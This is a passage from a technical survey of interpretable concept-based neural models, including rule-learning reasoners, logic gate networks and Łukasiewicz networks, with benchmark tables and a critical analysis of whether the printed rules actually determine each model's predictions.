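The smallest contribution is 1, so the model classifies the object as a banana. The model's rule is banana ↔ ¬round ∧ yellow. The literal for "soft" is false, but it is left out of the rule because its relevance is 0.

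To keep rules short, the concepts compete for relevance. Let γ_i be the logarithm of concept i's softmax share among the k concepts, and σ the sigmoid function. Then

ψ_i = σ(γ_i − (τ/k)·Σγ)

With τ at 1, a concept's relevance exceeds 0.5 if its γ is above the average. Since every γ is negative, a larger τ raises all the relevances and lengthens the rules.

Joining the rounded rules for many inputs with OR, as for Logic Explained Networks, gives a class rule that only approximates the model's behaviour.

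### Results on six datasets

Apart from MNIST-Addition, Barbiero and colleagues used these datasets:

- XOR has two concepts, and the label is their XOR, as in the earlier example.
- Trigonometry starts from three hidden random numbers. The concepts are their signs, and the label is whether the first two add up to more than zero.
- Dot has two random vectors. Each concept records whether a vector points roughly the same way as a reference vector, and the label is whether the two vectors point the same way as each other.
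- CelebA contains photographs of celebrities with labels for facial attributes.
- Mutagenicity contains 4,337 molecules, and the task is to predict which ones cause mutations.

Accuracy here is ROC AUC, the chance that a model scores a random member of a class above a random non-member. The Deep Concept Reasoner had its largest lead over interpretable models, up to about 25%, on Dot and CelebA. In the CelebA test, the models were trained on three attributes and then tested on a partly different set of three. The decision tree and logistic regression did little better than guessing, since their inputs had changed meaning. The Deep Concept Reasoner's role and relevance networks can take any embedding as input, including those of concepts absent in training.

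For MNIST-Addition, the network was trained with labels for the sums but not the digits. It reached 97.4% accuracy, against 97.2% to 98.0% for four systems that were given the rules of addition in advance. From 10,000 training pairs it produced 101 different rules. Of these, 100 were correct and covered every pair of digits, and the other, 3 + 6 = 8, was wrong and appeared only once. Someone had to match the network's unlabelled concepts to the digits afterwards, but this is still the best evidence that the model can find rules, because each rule had to pick the right two concepts out of twenty.

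Barbiero and colleagues also report that the model recovered the known rules for XOR and Trigonometry, but this result is weaker than it seems. The rules averaged exactly 2 literals for XOR and 3 for Trigonometry, so every rule contained every concept in its dataset. Such a rule is true for only one combination of concept values, so when it is true for an input, it just lists that input's values. In Trigonometry the third literal is also unnecessary, because the label depends only on the first two numbers. The error rates reported with these rules, at most 0.02%, measure how often rounding a rule changes its output.

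The Mutagenicity dataset has no concept labels, so Barbiero and colleagues took 30 concepts from a method that clusters the hidden states of a graph network. Many rules for mutagenic molecules contained phenols and dimethylamines, chemical groups that can be toxic in combination. This evidence is indirect, and the rules were long enough that they could include a harmful group by chance. They averaged 13.6 literals, compared with 4.8 for a decision tree.

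Barbiero and colleagues also ran two tests of the explanations themselves. In the stability test, they changed the inputs slightly, without changing the prediction, and measured how much the explanation changed, with zero meaning no change. LIME, a widely used method, explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model around it.

| Source of the explanation | XOR | Trigonometry | Dot | Mutagenicity |
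|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Concept Reasoner | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.165 | 0.000 |
| ReLU network | 0.939 | 0.110 | 0.148 | 0.995 |
| LIME | 0.984 | 0.013 | 0.592 | 1.900 |

The other test looked for counterfactuals, small changes to the concepts that would alter the prediction. Barbiero and colleagues flipped the most relevant concepts first and measured how much confidence remained, so lower scores are better. The Deep Concept Reasoner scored best on Trigonometry (0.255) and Dot (0.394). A decision tree did slightly better than it on XOR (0.339 against 0.344) and much better on Mutagenicity (0.185 against 0.705). Barbiero and colleagues claim the best score on three of the four datasets, but their table shows it on only two. The form of the rules also partly explains a quick loss of confidence, since a true conjunction becomes false as soon as one of its literals does.

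### When the choice of rule makes the decision

The evaluation of a rule can be completely transparent while the choice of the rule is not. Suppose the role network copies each concept's truth value, with a role of 1 for true concepts and 0 for false ones. Every literal is then true, and the model accepts the class. If the role network inverts the truth values instead, every literal is false and the model rejects the class. Here is what happens to a tennis ball, which is hard, round and yellow, when all three concepts are relevant:

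| Role network | Rule for "banana" | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | ¬soft ∧ round ∧ yellow | 1 |
| Inverts | soft ∧ ¬round ∧ ¬yellow | 0 |

In both cases the concept values are correct and the model evaluates the rule correctly. Whether the ball counts as a banana depends only on how the role network processed the embeddings, and users can't learn the reason from the rule. So Barbiero and colleagues exaggerate when they write that the model gives users "full knowledge and control" over the step from concepts to label.

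The results on Dot suggest that this happens in trained models too. The two concepts do not determine the label, and the decision tree and logistic regression received the same truth degrees as the Deep Concept Reasoner. The Reasoner's extra accuracy must therefore have come from the way it wrote rules. The results on Trigonometry suggest the same. Barbiero and colleagues attribute four errors there to wrongly predicted concepts, but in all four the first number was negative and the second positive, and in that case even the correct signs do not determine the label.

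The problem is limited in practice, partly because the role network reads one embedding at a time and so cannot coordinate its roles across concepts. To accept a class that the concepts do not support, it needs a sufficient signal in the embedding of every relevant concept. Rejecting a class is easier, because one false literal is enough. When the concepts determine the label, as in addition tasks, the network also gains little by bypassing them.

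Readers can also collect the rules for many inputs and look for absurd ones, such as a rule for round bananas. Among the 101 addition rules, they would find only one mistake, 3 + 6 = 8. But a concept can be negated in one rule and not in another without either rule being wrong. XOR, for example, needs c₁ ∧ ¬c₂ for some inputs and ¬c₁ ∧ c₂ for others.

In the addition task, Barbiero and colleagues made the network assign a single digit to each image and added a second predictor that received only the concept probabilities, so that training could not succeed through the embeddings alone.

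Debot and colleagues found that the Deep Concept Reasoner can make errors even when all its concepts are correct. They trained it on addition with digit labels, then replaced all its concept predictions with the true digits. Its accuracy rose from 90.7% to only 94.1%, while a bottleneck model with a multi-layer f reached 100%.

### Choosing from a fixed list

Each concept can appear in a conjunction as it is, appear negated or be absent, so 20 concepts allow 3²⁰ conjunctions, or about 3.5 billion. Nobody can inspect them all before the Deep Concept Reasoner goes into use. The Concept-Based Memory Reasoner, which Debot and colleagues proposed in 2024, instead learns a short list of rules for each class, at most 3 to 20 in their experiments. They call this list the rulebook. A neural network, the selector, reads the input and gives each rule a probability p(s|x). The prediction is

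p(y = 1 | x) = Σ_s p(s|x) · Π_i t_i(s)

where t_i(s) depends on the role of concept i in rule s. It is p(c_i|x) if the role is positive, 1 − p(c_i|x) if it is negative, and 1 if the concept is irrelevant.

For example, the invented blackbird rule from earlier could become two entries in a rulebook, one for males (yellow forehead ∧ black body) and one for females (yellow throat ∧ ¬black body). With the same truth degrees, the products for the two rules are 0.36 and 0.28. If the selector gives the male rule a probability of 0.9, the prediction is 0.9 × 0.36 + 0.1 × 0.28, or about 0.35, compared with 0.54 when the rules were joined with OR. Debot and colleagues rounded the concept values first in their experiments, to prevent leakage. With rounding, the male rule has the value 1 and the female rule 0, so the prediction is 0.9.

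Training maximises the following sum over the examples, where c and y are the true concept values and label:

Σ [ Σ_i log p(c_i|x) + log Σ_s p(s|x) · p(y|c, s) · R(c, s)^y ]

The first part trains the concept predictions, and p(y|c, s) rewards rules that give the correct label. The factor R favours rules that resemble the examples for which the selector picks them. It is a product with one term per concept: 1 if the role matches the concept's value, 0.5 if the role is "irrelevant", and 0 if the role contradicts the value. If all the birds that select a rule have black wings, the best role for "black wings" is positive. If only some of them do, "irrelevant" is the only role that never gives a zero. Because of the exponent y, R has no effect on examples outside the class.

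During training, the model gives each concept a probability for each role, and afterwards it keeps only the most likely role. Debot and colleagues compare these rules to prototypes because each rule describes a typical member of the class using named concepts.

The table gives their results in percent. "Hidden digits" is the addition task without the concepts for 0 and 1. The CelebA task is to predict three attributes, and an answer counts as correct only if all three are right. The CUB column covers 10 of the 200 species and gives ROC AUC, for which random guessing scores 50. The last column covers restaurant reviews, which the models classify as positive or negative.

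| Model | Addition | Hidden digits | CelebA | CUB | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, multi-layer f | 97.41 | 72.51 | 50.29 | 55.83 | 83.70 |
| Bottleneck, decision tree | 96.73 | 77.63 | 49.60 | 51.83 | 83.15 |
| Concept Embedding Model | 92.44 | 92.94 | 65.44 | 57.03 | 83.30 |
| Deep Concept Reasoner | 90.70 | 92.24 | 35.65 | 50.00 | 67.30 |
| Concept-Based Memory Reasoner | 97.25 | 94.65 | 63.17 | 60.07 | 85.14 |
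| Ordinary network | 83.26 | 83.26 | 65.33 | 64.07 | 88.67 |

The Memory Reasoner performs close to the ordinary network or better on every task. The Deep Concept Reasoner does much worse than in the tests by Barbiero and colleagues and is no better than guessing on CUB. Different settings may explain part of this, since Debot and colleagues used product logic and rounded concept values. Even so, the 2023 results may not carry over to other datasets.

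The learned rules match the known ones for addition in every run. In a test with coloured digits, the model also learned that colour is irrelevant to whether a digit is even. When it had too few rules for all the digit pairs, it merged some pairs, so that one rule for the sum 3 covered both 1 + 2 and 3 + 0. After the researchers added a separate rule for 1 + 2 and continued training, the old rule changed to cover only 3 + 0.

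### Checking every selection before use

A short rulebook makes it possible to prove things about the model without knowing which rule the selector will pick. Consider a rulebook with two concepts, c₁ for "yellow forehead" and c₂ for "white belly", and two rules for "blackbird":

- Rule 1: yellow forehead
- Rule 2: yellow forehead ∧ ¬white belly

Debot and colleagues translate such a rulebook into a formula with an extra variable for each rule, which is true if the selector picks that rule:

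(s₁ ⊕ s₂) ∧ (y ↔ (s₁ ∧ c₁) ∨ (s₂ ∧ c₁ ∧ ¬c₂))

The sign ⊕ means that exactly one of the two is true. A property holds for the model if it is true in every case that satisfies this formula. With two concepts and two rules there are eight cases:

| Yellow forehead | White belly | Answer if rule 1 is selected | Answer if rule 2 is selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | no |
| no | yes | no | no |
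| yes | no | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | yes | no |

The property "every bird classified as a blackbird has a yellow forehead" holds in all eight cases. It also holds if the selector spreads its probability over both rules, because both rules give 0 when the forehead is not yellow. The property "no bird classified as a blackbird has a white belly" fails in the last row when the selector picks rule 1. An expert could then add ¬white belly to rule 1 and repeat the check.

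Debot and colleagues used a simple program that tries every case. The number of cases doubles with each added concept, so this becomes impractical with many concepts, but standard verification software can handle larger formulas. For addition, they verified that no rule requires two different digits in the same image.

Debot and colleagues' check on CelebA depends on an additional assumption. Using a rulebook with 12 concepts, they verified that the model never predicts wavy hair for a bald person. Two of the three rules for wavy hair contain ¬bald. The third requires all 12 attributes, including "bald" and "blond hair", and they treat it as always false because nobody is both. However, the concept network predicts each attribute separately, so it could mark all 12 as present. The third rule would then predict wavy hair for someone the model has classified as bald, an unlikely case that a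 proof should still rule out.

These proofs also cover only the step from concept values to the label. If the model misclassifies a white forehead as yellow, it can label the bird a blackbird without violating the verified property.

### What the selector can still decide

Debot and colleagues prove that their model can in principle match any neural network that gives yes-or-no answers, whatever the concepts are. The proof needs only three rules: one with no literals, which is always true, one that requires every concept to be true, and one that requires every concept to be false. The selector answers "yes" by picking the rule without literals. It answers "no" by picking "every concept is true" if at least one concept is false, and "every concept is false" otherwise. The concepts then have no influence on the answer, and Debot and colleagues acknowledge that the selector becomes a "proxy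 for y".

The fixed list therefore shows how wide the gap is, but does not close it by itself. The selector can affect the answer only where the rules disagree. In the blackbird example, they disagree in one row out of four, and the concepts determine the answer in the other three. The three rules from the proof disagree in every row.

Some of the learned rulebooks come close to the second extreme. When Debot and colleagues left only one concept in CelebA, "five o'clock shadow", the model learned three rules for black hair: the rule without literals, "shadow" and "no shadow". They agree that these rules are not meaningful. The rulebook for negative reviews, with 12 concepts, also contains a rule without literals, and three rules that each require the food to be good, bad and unknown at the same time. The selector can therefore produce either answer for any review by choosing among these rules.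 The rulebook doesn't show how often the selector chooses them, but counting its selections on test data would.

In the addition task with hidden digits, the model has no concepts for 0 and 1, so the pairs 1 + 3 and 0 + 3 are both represented only by a single 3. The rulebooks for the sums 3 and 4 both contain the rule "3 and no other digit", so the selector must use the images to tell the two sums apart. The model reaches 94.65% accuracy, compared with 77.63% for a decision tree on the same concepts, and most of this gain comes from information that the rules do not contain.

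A simple remedy is to give the selector the concept predictions instead of the image features, so that the label depends on the image only through the concepts. Debot and colleagues did this in the ordinary addition task, and accuracy was still 97.25%. But this makes the model a concept bottleneck again, and it loses its advantage when important concepts are missing.

Even so, the Memory Reasoner is easier to check than the Deep Concept Reasoner. A rulebook that leaves every decision to the selector fails almost any verification, because the rule without literals allows a "yes" for every combination of concepts. Users can detect this problem before they rely on the model.

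Explanations of negative answers remain weak in either case. The model answers "no" when the selected rule is false, even if another rule in the list is true for the same input. Debot and colleagues acknowledge this focus on positive explanations as a limitation.

### Rules for the concepts themselves

In both models, the concept values still come from an opaque network. Debot, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning*, extend the rulebook to the concepts. Their Hierarchical Concept Memory Reasoner predicts a few source concepts directly from the image, along with an embedding that holds other information. It then predicts every other concept from its "parents", the concepts that appear in its rules:

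p(C_i = 1) = Σ_k p(S_i = k | embedding, parents) · (value of rule k on the parents)

S_i is the choice among the rules for concept i. The model learned 5 rules per concept on CUB and 10 on the other datasets.

The rules must not be circular, with "black throat" depending on "yellow throat" and vice versa. The model therefore learns a priority number for each concept, and a concept's rules can use only concepts with a higher priority. Debot and colleagues prove that this always prevents circular rules and still allows every non-circular arrangement of concepts.

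Among the rules learned on CUB is

black throat ← ¬yellow throat

Taken literally, this rule would give a black throat to every bird without a yellow one. It works only because the selector applies it to suitable birds. CIFAR10, a dataset of small photographs, yielded the rule "hooves ← long neck", which fits the horses in the dataset but would wrongly predict hooves for a swan. Debot and colleagues stress that the arrows show how the model computes its predictions and do not represent causes in the world.

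The hierarchy lets a correction to one concept change others. Suppose the model has missed a yellow throat and used the rule above to predict a black one. If a birder sets "yellow throat" to true, the rule now gives false for "black throat", and any concepts that depend on "black throat" also change. The correction also goes to the selector, which may pick a different rule. In a model that predicts each concept independently, correcting one concept does not change the others.

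Debot and colleagues report that their hierarchical model predicts concepts about as accurately as competing models on CUB, MNIST-Addition, CIFAR10 and a synthetic dataset. After corrections, it improved far more than a network with independent concepts. It also did as well as or better than other models that link the concepts when the corrections followed its own graph, but when they came in random order on CUB, a model that learns correlations between concepts did better.

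In another test, the researchers supplied rules that define 18 concepts of the addition task in terms of 10 others. Accuracy then stayed high even with few concept labels, because an error in a defined concept also helped train the concepts in its rule.

The selector can control more concepts as the hierarchy grows. Debot and colleagues prove that two rules per concept are enough to match any network, for example "the parent is true" and "the parent is false". One of these rules always gives "yes" and the other "no", so the selector could set every concept except the source concepts to either value, and a reader would still see a chain of correctly applied rules. Users can verify this model in the same way as the earlier one, for example to check that a bird with black wings never also gets white wings.

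### Rules composed by language models

All the models so far learn their rules from labelled examples. A large language model can instead write rules from general knowledge, which gives every condition a name from the start. An earlier system, Symbol-LLM, did this using only the class names, but the resulting rules can be useless for images. For basophils, a type of white blood cell, it proposed "presence of allergic response", which is medically relevant but not visible under a microscope.

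Sinha, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-RuleNet*, base the rules on training pictures. Their system works in four steps:

1. A vision-language model lists visible features in a sample of training images from each class.
2. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, uses these features to propose symbols, which are short descriptions of what an image may show, and combines up to three of them into a conjunction.
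3. The language model scores how well each rule fits the class and its features, and the system keeps rules that score above 0.7.
4. For a new image, a vision-language model answers a yes-or-no question about each symbol, and the probability of "yes" serves as the truth degree.

A rule's value is the smallest truth degree among its symbols, and a class takes the value of its best rule. These are Gödel's AND and OR. However, the final score also includes the vision-language model's own direct answer:

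score = (1 − λ) · direct answer + λ · rule value

In one example, the direct answer assigns a probability of 0.48 to basophil, the correct cell type, and 0.52 to another type. The best basophil rule has a value of 0.95. With λ at 0.5, the basophil score rises to about 0.72, and the system gives the correct answer.

Sinha and colleagues tested the system on blood cells, skin conditions, two sets of satellite images and photographs of living things. The table shows accuracy in percent for two vision-language models. "Names only" means rules in the style of Symbol-LLM.

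| Dataset | InstructBLIP alone | Names only | Concept-RuleNet | LLaVA-1.6 alone | Names only | Concept-RuleNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 11.55 | 13.56 | 18.09 | 10.05 | 9.67 | 19.35 |
| Skin conditions | 5.05 | 5.05 | 8.54 | 36.68 | 38.19 | 48.74 |
| Satellite (UC Merced) | 41.33 | 48.00 | 57.33 | 38.66 | 49.33 | 50.66 |
| Satellite (WHU) | 14.28 | 14.28 | 20.40 | 27.27 | 28.43 | 28.43 |
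| Living things | 52.13 | 52.65 | 53.21 | 61.30 | 61.30 | 63.45 |

Concept-RuleNet matches or beats the other two approaches in every comparison, but many of the scores are too low for practical use. The vision-language models date from 2023 and 2024 and were not trained on these tasks, so current models would probably have higher baseline scores. Using a specialised medical model to judge symbols raised accuracy on skin conditions to 66.33% with LLaVA-1.6, but lowered it on blood cells to 13.21%. An extended version that also checks that symbols typical of other classes are absent added about 1 to 6 points with InstructBLIP.

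Giving the language model the features visible in training images raised accuracy on the UC Merced images from 48.00% to 49.50% when it used them for its initial symbols, to 55.10% when it also used them to propose further symbols, and to 57.33% when it used them to score the rules as well. The symbols were also more likely to be present in the images, although a vision-language model made that judgement too.

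However, the rules only partly determine the decision. On the same images, accuracy was 49.33% with λ at 0.3, 57.33% at 0.7 and 48.00% at 0.9. The system is most accurate when the opaque direct answer has substantial weight, and that answer can override the rule shown to the reader.

*CLMN* (Yang, 2025) adapts the Deep Concept Reasoner to restaurant reviews, with concepts such as food, service and noise. The printed formula for its rules combines only the outputs of its role and relevance networks and contains no truth degrees. A separate layer predicts the label, taking the text features and concept embeddings as input. Correcting a rule would therefore not change the label, and the rule and label can conflict for the same review.

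## Layers made of logical operations on concepts

Some models build f from units that are logical operations on concepts. Training determines which concepts each unit combines and how, and the same formula then applies to every input. By contrast, a rule extracted from a network can disagree with the network, and a model that writes or selects rules uses an opaque component to do so.

### Alternating AND and OR layers

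*Scalable Rule-Based Representation Learning for Interpretable Classification* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Rule-based Representation Learner (RRL). Its logical layers take yes-or-no features and contain AND units and OR units. Each connection has a weight of 1, which includes the input, or 0, which leaves it out. An AND unit that includes "yellow forehead" and "black body" computes yellow forehead ∧ black body. A final linear layer gives each rule a weight for each class and adds up the weights of the rules that are true.

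Stacked layers can produce either an OR of ANDs (DNF) or an AND of ORs (CNF), and the choice can greatly affect the rule's length. A rule that requires at least one feature from each of five pairs has 10 literals in CNF. In DNF it has 160, because it needs 32 conjunctions of five literals each.

### Why long products stall training

Gradient descent changes weights in small steps, so training also needs a version of the network with connections between 0 and 1. For inputs h_j and connections w_j, Wang and colleagues start from these extensions of product logic:

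- AND: Π_j [1 − w_j·(1 − h_j)]
- OR: 1 − Π_j (1 − w_j·h_j)

A connection of 0 sets its factor to 1, so the input doesn't affect the product. Multiplying many factors can make training difficult, because a small change in one factor changes the AND by that amount times the product of all the others. With 50 other factors of 0.9, this product is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. With 500, it is about 10⁻²³, and training gets almost no signal about which connections to change.

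The remedy is to pass the product v through a function based on its logarithm:

P(v) = 1 / (1 − log v)

P(1) is 1, and P(v) approaches 0 as v does, so the unit still works as an AND when all values are 0 or 1. But P falls much more slowly than v. The table shows how strongly the output responds to one factor when every factor is 0.9.

| Other factors | Plain product | With P |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.027 |
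| 500 | 0.00000000000000000000001 | 0.0004 |

The tradeoff is that the unit no longer follows a t-norm. It gives about 0.59 for "1 AND 0.5", where a t-norm must give 0.5. This does not affect the final rules, because only training uses the continuous version.

In *Learning Interpretable Rules for Scalable Data Representation and Classification*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) later replaced these formulas with ones that ordinary matrix multiplication can compute, which saves time and memory. Training with the original product formulas failed on two of their large datasets.

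### Training the rounded network

A network that works with connections of 0.6 and 0.4 may fail once they become 1 and 0. Wang and colleagues warn that when a similar network from 2020 was large, its rules could behave quite differently from the network itself.

Gradient descent can't train the rounded network directly. If two connected inputs of an AND unit are false, changing any one connection leaves the unit false, so the gradient is zero. Wang and colleagues therefore run both the rounded network and the continuous one. They measure the rounded network's error and send it back through the continuous network to update the weights, a method they call Gradient Grafting. They also test with the rounded network, so the rules people read are the ones that produce the predictions.

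On 14 datasets, the RRL had an average rank of 2.50 among 15 models, ahead of XGBoost, a widely used ensemble of decision trees, at 3.50 and a single decision tree at 12.14. Wang and colleagues do not claim a significant advantage over XGBoost. Most of the datasets are tables. The RRL has to flatten an image into a row of pixels, so it would need a concept network to identify parts such as foreheads and bellies before it could learn rules about them.

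One trained RRL predicts whether a patient's mild cognitive impairment will progress to Alzheimer's disease. It has six rules and an F1 score of 0.87. The last column gives each rule's weight for "progresses" minus its weight for "does not".

| Rule | Weight |
|---|---|
| AV45 > 1.222 ∧ entorhinal cortex ≤ 3,874 mm³ | +1.04 |
| FAQ > 0.5 ∧ ADAS13 > 15.5 | +1.25 |
| FDG > 1.24 ∧ hippocampus > 5,900 | −0.77 |
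| ABETA > 573.2 ∧ hippocampus > 6,128 ∧ CDRSB ≤ 1.75 | −0.77 |
| AV45 > 1.176 ∧ TAU > 201.5 | +0.62 |
| LDELTOTAL > 3.5 | −0.65 |
| Starting value | +0.40 |

AV45 and FDG are measured from brain scans, ABETA and TAU from spinal fluid, and the other abbreviated features from cognitive tests. If only the AV45–entorhinal rule and the FDG rule are true, the total is 0.40 + 1.04 − 0.77 = 0.67, and the network predicts progression. If the ABETA rule is also true, the total drops to −0.10, and the network no longer predicts progression. No single rule determines the prediction, so a doctor needs the weights as well as the rules.

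### Learning which gate to use

*Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2022) fixes the connections between units and learns which logical operation each unit performs. Each unit receives two randomly chosen inputs. A truth table for two inputs has four rows, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible functions, or gates. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025) sorts them into four ANDs, four ORs, two XORs, two constants and four gates that pass on one input, unchanged or negated.

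During training, each unit computes all 16 gates in product logic and averages them:

output = Σ_i p_i · gate_i(a, b)

The probabilities p_i come from a softmax over 16 learned numbers. After training, the unit keeps only its most probable gate.

Suppose a unit receives "yellow forehead" and "black body", and its gate probabilities are 0.40 for AND, 0.35 for OR, 0.25 for XOR and 0 for the other 13 gates.

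| Forehead, body | AND | OR | XOR | Unit before fixing | Unit after fixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.9, 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.18 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the unit behaves like an OR before its gate is fixed and like an AND afterwards. In the last row, choosing the gate lowers the output from 0.58 to 0.18, and rounding the inputs to 1 and 0 introduces a second error by lowering it to 0. Trained units usually favour one gate much more strongly than this one.

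### LogicCBMs: gates on top of a concept bottleneck

Petersen and colleagues designed their gates for speed and used them to combine pixels. *LogicCBMs* (Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues, 2025) applies the gates to named concepts. It leaves the concept network g unchanged and inserts a layer of gates between g and the usual linear layer. On CUB, each of the 250 gates receives a random pair of the 312 concepts. Learned pairs worked no better. If the pairs are drawn independently, about a fifth of the concepts feed no gate, so correcting one of them cannot change the label.

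A LogicCBM gate does not average its 16 functions. It multiplies each function's output by its probability and takes the largest result:

output = max_i p_i · gate_i(a, b)

With the probabilities above, the output is 0.35 if exactly one concept is true, from OR, and 0.40 if both are, from AND. The unit behaves more like an OR, although AND has the highest probability. The most probable function can change from one photograph to the next, so a single printed gate only approximates the unit.

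The "formula" for a class is a weighted sum of gate outputs. One gate for the grasshopper sparrow is "grey primary colour XOR olive belly", and one for beach houses is "railing OR reading". A gate for the ringed kingfisher is "spotted wings → black upper parts". Every bird without spotted wings satisfies this implication, so this gate can help to identify a kingfisher only in combination with other gates.

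Vemuri and colleagues tested the model on CUB and three other image datasets. AwA2 has 50 kinds of animals and 85 concepts. CIFAR100 has 100 kinds of objects, for which a language model generated 925 concepts. SUN has 539 types of scenes and 102 concepts. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | CUB | AwA2 | CIFAR100 | SUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, linear f | 75.20 | 88.81 | 55.39 | about 85 |
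| Bottleneck, multi-layer f | 72.63 | 89.15 | 65.00 | – |
| LogicCBM | 81.13 | 90.04 | 68.46 | about 85 |
| LogicCBM with 8 gate types | 63.32 | 86.39 | 59.45 | – |

The eight gate types are AND, OR, the constants and the gates that pass on one input. Without the other gates, such as XOR and implication, the model did worse on CUB than a linear f. Adding more layers also lowered accuracy on CUB, to 77.62% with two and 58.76% with three, but these layers were narrower, so depth may not be the cause. When Vemuri and colleagues attached a gate layer to a trained linear model and continued training, accuracy on CUB rose from 75.20% to 79.21%.

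The gain on CUB may be partly due to a weak baseline, since Koh and colleagues' joint model had already reached 80.1% with a linear f.

Some of the accuracy may also come from leakage. A LogicCBM given the true concept labels instead of predicted ones reached only 64% on CUB, still better than the ψ network's 51%. The predicted values therefore carry more information about the species than the labels do. This may be leakage, or the predictions may average out the crowdworkers' mistakes. Raising the weight of the concept loss from 0.01 to 0.1 cut accuracy from 81.55% to 47.16%, so the model classifies species better when training puts less weight on getting the concepts right.

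On synthetic tasks with known rules, the gates recovered the correct formulas. For pictures of simple shapes, the model learned rules such as ¬(c₁ ⊕ c₂) ∧ c₃, where ⊕ is XOR. It made no errors, while the Deep Concept Reasoner misclassified 0.4% to 1.7% of the pictures. In this task, the gates were the outputs, with no weighted sum after them.

### Corrections in a LogicCBM

Vemuri and colleagues replaced the values of 4, 8 or 10 randomly chosen concepts with the true values for misclassified birds. In the LogicCBM, they replaced the outputs of half as many gates, since each gate combines two concepts. These replacements corrected a larger share of errors in the LogicCBM than in the other models.

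They also corrected only the most misleading concept or gate, the one whose weights for the true and predicted classes differed most, and measured how much the model's confidence in the true class rose. On CUB, confidence rose by an average of 0.52 for the LogicCBM and 0.21 for the linear model, although the linear model received two corrections for each gate. On CIFAR100, the figures were 0.41 and 0.08.

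These tests do not closely match what a birder would do. The tests changed individual gates, but a birder who corrects "yellow forehead" changes every gate that uses it. Finding the most misleading gate also requires knowing the true species, which a user would not know. The averages include only the birds whose classification the correction fixed, so they don't show how often one correction is enough.

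### Neurons that are exactly formulas

An ordinary neuron can compute the Łukasiewicz AND, max(a + b − 1, 0), if its output stays between 0 and 1:

output = min(1, max(0, Σ_j w_j·x_j + b))

*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (Leandro, 2026) builds on a 1998 result about when a neuron in a Łukasiewicz network exactly computes a logical formula. All its weights must be −1, 0 or 1. A weight of −1 negates the input, and a weight of 0 removes it. If p weights are 1 and n weights are −1, the neuron is an AND of its literals when the bias b is 1 − p, and an OR when b is n.

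For the female blackbird rule, yellow throat ∧ ¬black body, the weights are 1 and −1 and the bias is 0. If the truth degrees are 0.7 for yellow throat and 0.6 for black body, the output is 0.1, the same value as under Łukasiewicz logic earlier. The concept values do not need to be rounded.

The logical operation a neuron computes depends on its bias as well as its weights. With three weights of 1, a neuron computes AND if its bias is −2 and OR if its bias is 0. With a bias of −1, it computes neither AND nor OR, but outputs 1 when at least two of its three yes-or-no inputs are true.

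For neurons like this, Leandro's procedure splits the inputs into a tree of two-input neurons, tries every split, and keeps the closest match. It measures closeness as exp(−d), where d is the average difference between the outputs of the original neuron and the tree. For the two-out-of-three neuron, one candidate is (a ∨ b) ∧ c. It is wrong only when a and b are true and c is false, one case in eight, so its score is exp(−0.125), or about 0.88. The procedure can't produce the exact formula (a ∧ b) ∨ ((a ∨ b) ∧ c), because that formula uses a and b twice and the splits use each input once.

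Leandro compares three ways of pushing weights to whole numbers:

- Levenberg–Marquardt, a fast method for small networks, lets the weights drift towards whole numbers but does not guarantee that they arrive. Leandro combines it with shortcut connections.
- Straight-through training rounds every weight to −1, 0 or 1 whenever the network computes an output, and updates a hidden unrounded copy.
- Proximal training adds penalties that vanish when every weight is 0 and discourage values between −1, 0 and 1.

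A shortcut connection adds a layer's input to its output. The neuron that adds them has two inputs with weights of 1, so it is an AND if its bias settles at −1 and an OR if it settles at 0. This holds even if the layer inside the shortcut has no exact formula, although the complete rule is then still approximate. On the heart disease data, shortcuts raised the number of Levenberg–Marquardt runs that reached whole numbers from zero to nine out of ten.

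| Dataset | Levenberg–Marquardt runs reaching whole numbers | Accuracy | Straight-through accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 6 of 10 | 66.8% | 66.5% |
| Heart disease | 9 of 10 | 57.0% | 60.7% |
| MONK-1 | 7 of 10 | 56.5% | 60.0% |
| MONK-2 | 7 of 10 | 63.1% | 70.4% |
| MONK-3 | 10 of 10 | 71.4% | 63.2% |
| Breast cancer | 0 of 10 | 63.2% | 57.2% |

The two other methods reached whole numbers in every run, but their neurons often needed the approximate procedure. Proximal training usually produced a network that gave everyone the same answer. These accuracies are low, and some runs were far better than the average. The MONK tasks ask for a hidden rule about cartoon robots. The best run on MONK-3 took six steps to find this formula, which is 97.2% accurate:

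¬(body shape ∨ jacket colour)

The printed formula does not specify the shape or the colour. Leandro attributes the remaining 2.8% to noise, but the task's original definition also accepts robots with a green jacket and a sword. This second condition adds 12 of the 432 test robots, or 2.8%.

A proximal run on heart disease found a rule with only five of 22 features. After moving the negations inwards, it reads:

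disease = (blood pressure ∨ ST depression ∨ blocked vessels) ∧ (¬heart rate ∨ blocked vessels ∨ no chest pain symptoms)

ST depression is a change in the heart's electrical signal during exercise. Suppose a patient has a blood pressure of 0.27 and a heart rate of 0.79, both scaled to between 0 and 1, and every other input is zero. The two brackets then give 0.27 and 0.21, and their AND is 0, so the rule classifies the patient as healthy. The rule was 85.0% accurate and identified 21 of the 24 patients who had the disease. That accuracy is hard to reconcile with Leandro's summary, in which all ten proximal runs on this dataset scored 60.0%.

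### Is the printed rule the computation?

| Network | Printed rule |
|---|---|
| RRL | Exact, if it includes the final weights |
| Learned gates after fixing | Exact, if it includes the final count of true outputs |
| LogicCBM | Approximate, because each unit keeps several gates |
| Łukasiewicz network, all neurons fit | Exact, even for values between 0 and 1 |
| Łukasiewicz network, some neurons do not fit | Approximate, with a measured error for each neuron |

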